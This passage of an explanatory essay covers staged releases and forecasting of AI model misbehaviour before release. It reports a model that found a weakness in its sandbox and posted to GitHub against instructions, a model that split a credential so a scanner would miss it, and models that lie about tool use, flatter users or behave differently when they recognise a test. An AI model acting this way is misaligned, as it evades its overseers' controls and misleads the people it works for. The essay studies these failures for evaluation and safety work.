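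Huang and colleagues prove that this happens in general for *linear MDPs*, environments in which d numbers describe each state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those numbers. In the worst case, the number of deployments is at least on the order of

H / log_d(N·H),

where H is the number of steps in a run. The logarithm means that extra data in each deployment is a poor substitute for extra deployments. The bound applies even if the learner can mix many policies within one deployment. If each deployment has to use a single policy that never acts at random, the minimum rises to the order of d·H, because one such policy explores only a few of the d·H independent directions.

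Their algorithms come close to these limits. One needs H deployments, provided some policy can reach every direction often enough. Another uses a single non-random policy in each deployment, and needs less data if it can use more deployments. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, it needs 10¹⁵ runs in each of 201 deployments, or about 400 million in each of 601.

The same problem arises when a situation occurs only after earlier steps go well. Huang and colleagues give the example of a multi-stage treatment. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, and doctors learn little about the later stages. Similarly, a hospital robot that can't yet get through the lobby produces no data about the wards upstairs, however many times it tries.

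These results partly support the first premise, that some definite property governs difficulty, because d and H limit how fast a learner can proceed in the worst case. But the results don't give the number of deployments needed for a particular hospital, which may be much easier than the worst case. They also don't limit harm, because the algorithms are designed to try what they have the least data on, and a single deployment can include any number of accidents. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a safety requirement but leave open how to define it. A harm limit would probably increase the number of deployments, since the robot could take only small steps beyond what was already known to be safe, but their bounds don't show how large the increase would be.

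### Limiting damage and measuring difficulty

A hospital might use a stage of a release to limit the damage from a bad robot or to measure how hard it is for a robot to learn the hospital safely. These aims often conflict.

Starting a release where failure matters least helps limit damage. Cloudflare sends new versions to free customers before paying ones, and a hospital would probably start its robot in a quiet ward whose staff are patient. But to measure difficulty, the hospital needs to test the robot in wards that represent the whole building, including the emergency department, because a good month in the quiet ward mostly shows that that ward is easy.

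The comparison with a control group has a similar limitation. According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's tool for judging canaries is meant to detect whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the old version, not to establish whether it is healthy in absolute terms. If the old robots block a corridor twice a day, new robots that do the same will pass. The comparison is also impossible for a hospital's first robot, because there is no old version.

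Stopping early also makes the measurement less precise, even though it protects people. Suppose a hospital withdraws its robot after the first injury, on the 200th trip. The 95% confidence interval for the injury rate runs from about one in 7,900 trips to one in 54. Stopping was the right decision, but the hospital still can't tell whether the robot would injure someone every few days or once in several months.

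Some changes to a stage would improve the measurement without exposing many more people. The hospital could choose wards at random instead of asking for volunteers. It could put all six robots in one wing for a night to see what happens when the lift is busy. It could also create conditions that ordinary traffic rarely produces, as CrowdStrike now does by testing every field of its rules with a specific value.

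## Forecasting how a language model will behave after release

A staged release reveals a fault only after some users have encountered it. Chatbot developers can do part of the measuring before release by having a new model respond to past conversations without showing anyone its answers. They can then forecast how often a finished model will fail in a familiar kind of use, but not how hard it is to learn safe behaviour in a new one.

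### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls its method *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, and delete everything after each one.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
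4. Let another language model grade each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a train time, and it looked the time up. If the new model gets the same request and falsely claims to have looked it up, the grader counts one case of lying about tool use.

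The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and encouraging emotional dependence. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

The second premise, that measuring costs less and does less harm than learning, holds unusually well here. Only the graders read the replayed replies, so a bad reply hurts no one. But the method needs a record of real use, and people had to put up with an earlier model's errors while OpenAI collected the record.

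### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer first wants to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. One of OpenAI's usual tests for this is a set of "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

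Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so these percentages overstate how useful the method is in practice. In the other 14 comparisons, simulation got the direction right eight times and challenging prompts nine times, little better than chance. But a developer does know how large a change the simulation predicts, and by the published rates, simulation got the direction right in 10 of the 12 cases where it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold.

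OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is only limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, whichever model is in use. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88, compared with 0.87 from reusing the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

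Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that simulation would beat this naive method, and overall it didn't. It gave better forecasts for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did well on behaviours that changed by at least 1.5-fold, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases, and badly on the rest, where it was closer in 3 of 9. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

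| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The last row shows the method's worst failure. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been only about three times too low.

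The team filed its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulator and filed a second set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The update changed the predictions but not the list of behaviours or the scoring rule. The first set didn't beat the naive method overall either.

### Where the errors came from

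A simulation can be wrong because it doesn't reproduce the real service, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate).

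The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from the simulator. Suppose the simulated rate is 12 on old conversations and 10 on new ones, and the real rate is 20. The ratios are 12/10 = 1.2 and 10/20 = 0.5, so the forecast is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times the real rate. The first error raises the forecast and the second lowers it, so they partly cancel.

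For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real service, a difference they have since fixed.

This is encouraging for the third premise, that a measurement still holds at full scale, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released months apart. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, provides a harder test. With it, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation picked the better of two models only 64% of the time. That is still better than chance, so outside auditors without access to OpenAI's records can learn something from public conversations.

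### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent that writes code also runs commands, edits files and sends requests over the network. If developers let an unreleased agent do this on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. This is the circularity objection again. OpenAI addresses it by having a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used a coding agent. A third model, acting as judge, saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator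 against this judge, so a different judge might be better at telling the sessions apart.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

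Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses today may produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. That probability, p, shows how close a query comes to causing a failure even if no failure occurs. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate p for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.
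2. Convert the ten highest values to scores, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

If Q(n) is the value of p that only one query in n exceeds, the line gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, the right side shrinks as n grows, and Q(n) rises towards 1. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. It shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60.

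By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. This method can support a stronger conclusion because it assumes that the most dangerous queries follow a regular pattern.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

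Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast can fail if queries after release differ from the test queries, because the method assumes both come from the same distribution. It can also miss a separate kind of query that always causes a failure. If one query in 50,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 has a 98% chance of including none, and the ten highest values then contain no evidence of it. Google's 2025 outage had a similar cause, since no policy with blank fields occurred during the staged rollout.

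### A failure rate is not a measure of difficulty

Lying about tools was three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, although people used both for ordinary chat. The rate therefore depends on the model as well as the environment. It also doesn't show how much training, or how many bad replies to real users, would be needed to lower it.

A forecast, like a pilot, covers only the version tested, so a system that keeps learning from its users would need a new forecast after each update. The method also needs conversations to replay, so it is least useful for new kinds of use, where developers most need to know what will go wrong. For those uses, developers have to rely on limited releases.

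### What limited releases found

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The company first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff, and found failures that its existing tests had missed.

Even a limited trial can cause an error that nobody can undo. In one internal evaluation at OpenAI, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post to GitHub. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up when it did. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

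In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them later, so that the credential never passed through the scanner whole. Checks on single actions missed the problem because each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is good evidence that the pilot found real problems, but weaker evidence that the fix works in general, because the replay used situations where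 OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved.

Limited trials can also miss a problem if they measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, within days because it flattered users too much. The update had done well in tests before release, and the few users who tried it early had liked it, but users' approval is a poor measure of whether a model flatters them.

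### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, forecasts based on tests will be too optimistic. Models now commonly recognise tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

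A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Experiments that measured the effect have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

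In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what the objection predicts. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate.

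The best way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to make them resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a realistic imitation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test.

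This reply works best for common situations, because a developer can copy them from real records. The most serious failures are the hardest to test realistically. To find out whether a model would sabotage a safety project, for example, researchers usually have to invent the project, and GPT-5.2 labelled almost every such scenario as a test.

Even a realistic test depends on graders noticing misbehaviour. OpenAI's graders identify invented facts partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which may indicate that a claim is untrue. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. If models' reasoning stops revealing misbehaviour, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall even though the real rate hasn't changed.

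### Users and attackers who adapt

People change how they use a model once they learn what it can do. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new tools, world events and seasonal habits as reasons why old conversations may not match future ones. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations available, which helps when use changes gradually. The effect of changed conversations was small between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but that is weak evidence about a model that can suddenly do something new.

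Attackers adapt on purpose, whereas Jones and colleagues assume that they send queries without learning from the results. In the example above, the worst query in 100,000 had a one-in-60 chance of producing a dangerous answer. An attacker who found that query and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one such answer. If the attacker then published the query, many others could use it, and the queries after release would no longer resemble the test queries.

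Developers can search for such queries before release, but they may find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place, as Jones and colleagues point out. Jones and colleagues also suggest recalculating the forecast during deployment as new queries arrive. That would detect a gradual rise in risk, but a new attack can succeed before it appears in the data.

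A limited release exposes a model to real attackers, but perhaps not to many. In August 2025, Anthropic began a small pilot of an agent that operates a web browser. A web page can contain hidden instructions that take control of the agent. Criminals have little reason to plant such instructions for an agent that hardly anyone uses, so a small pilot may see few attacks.
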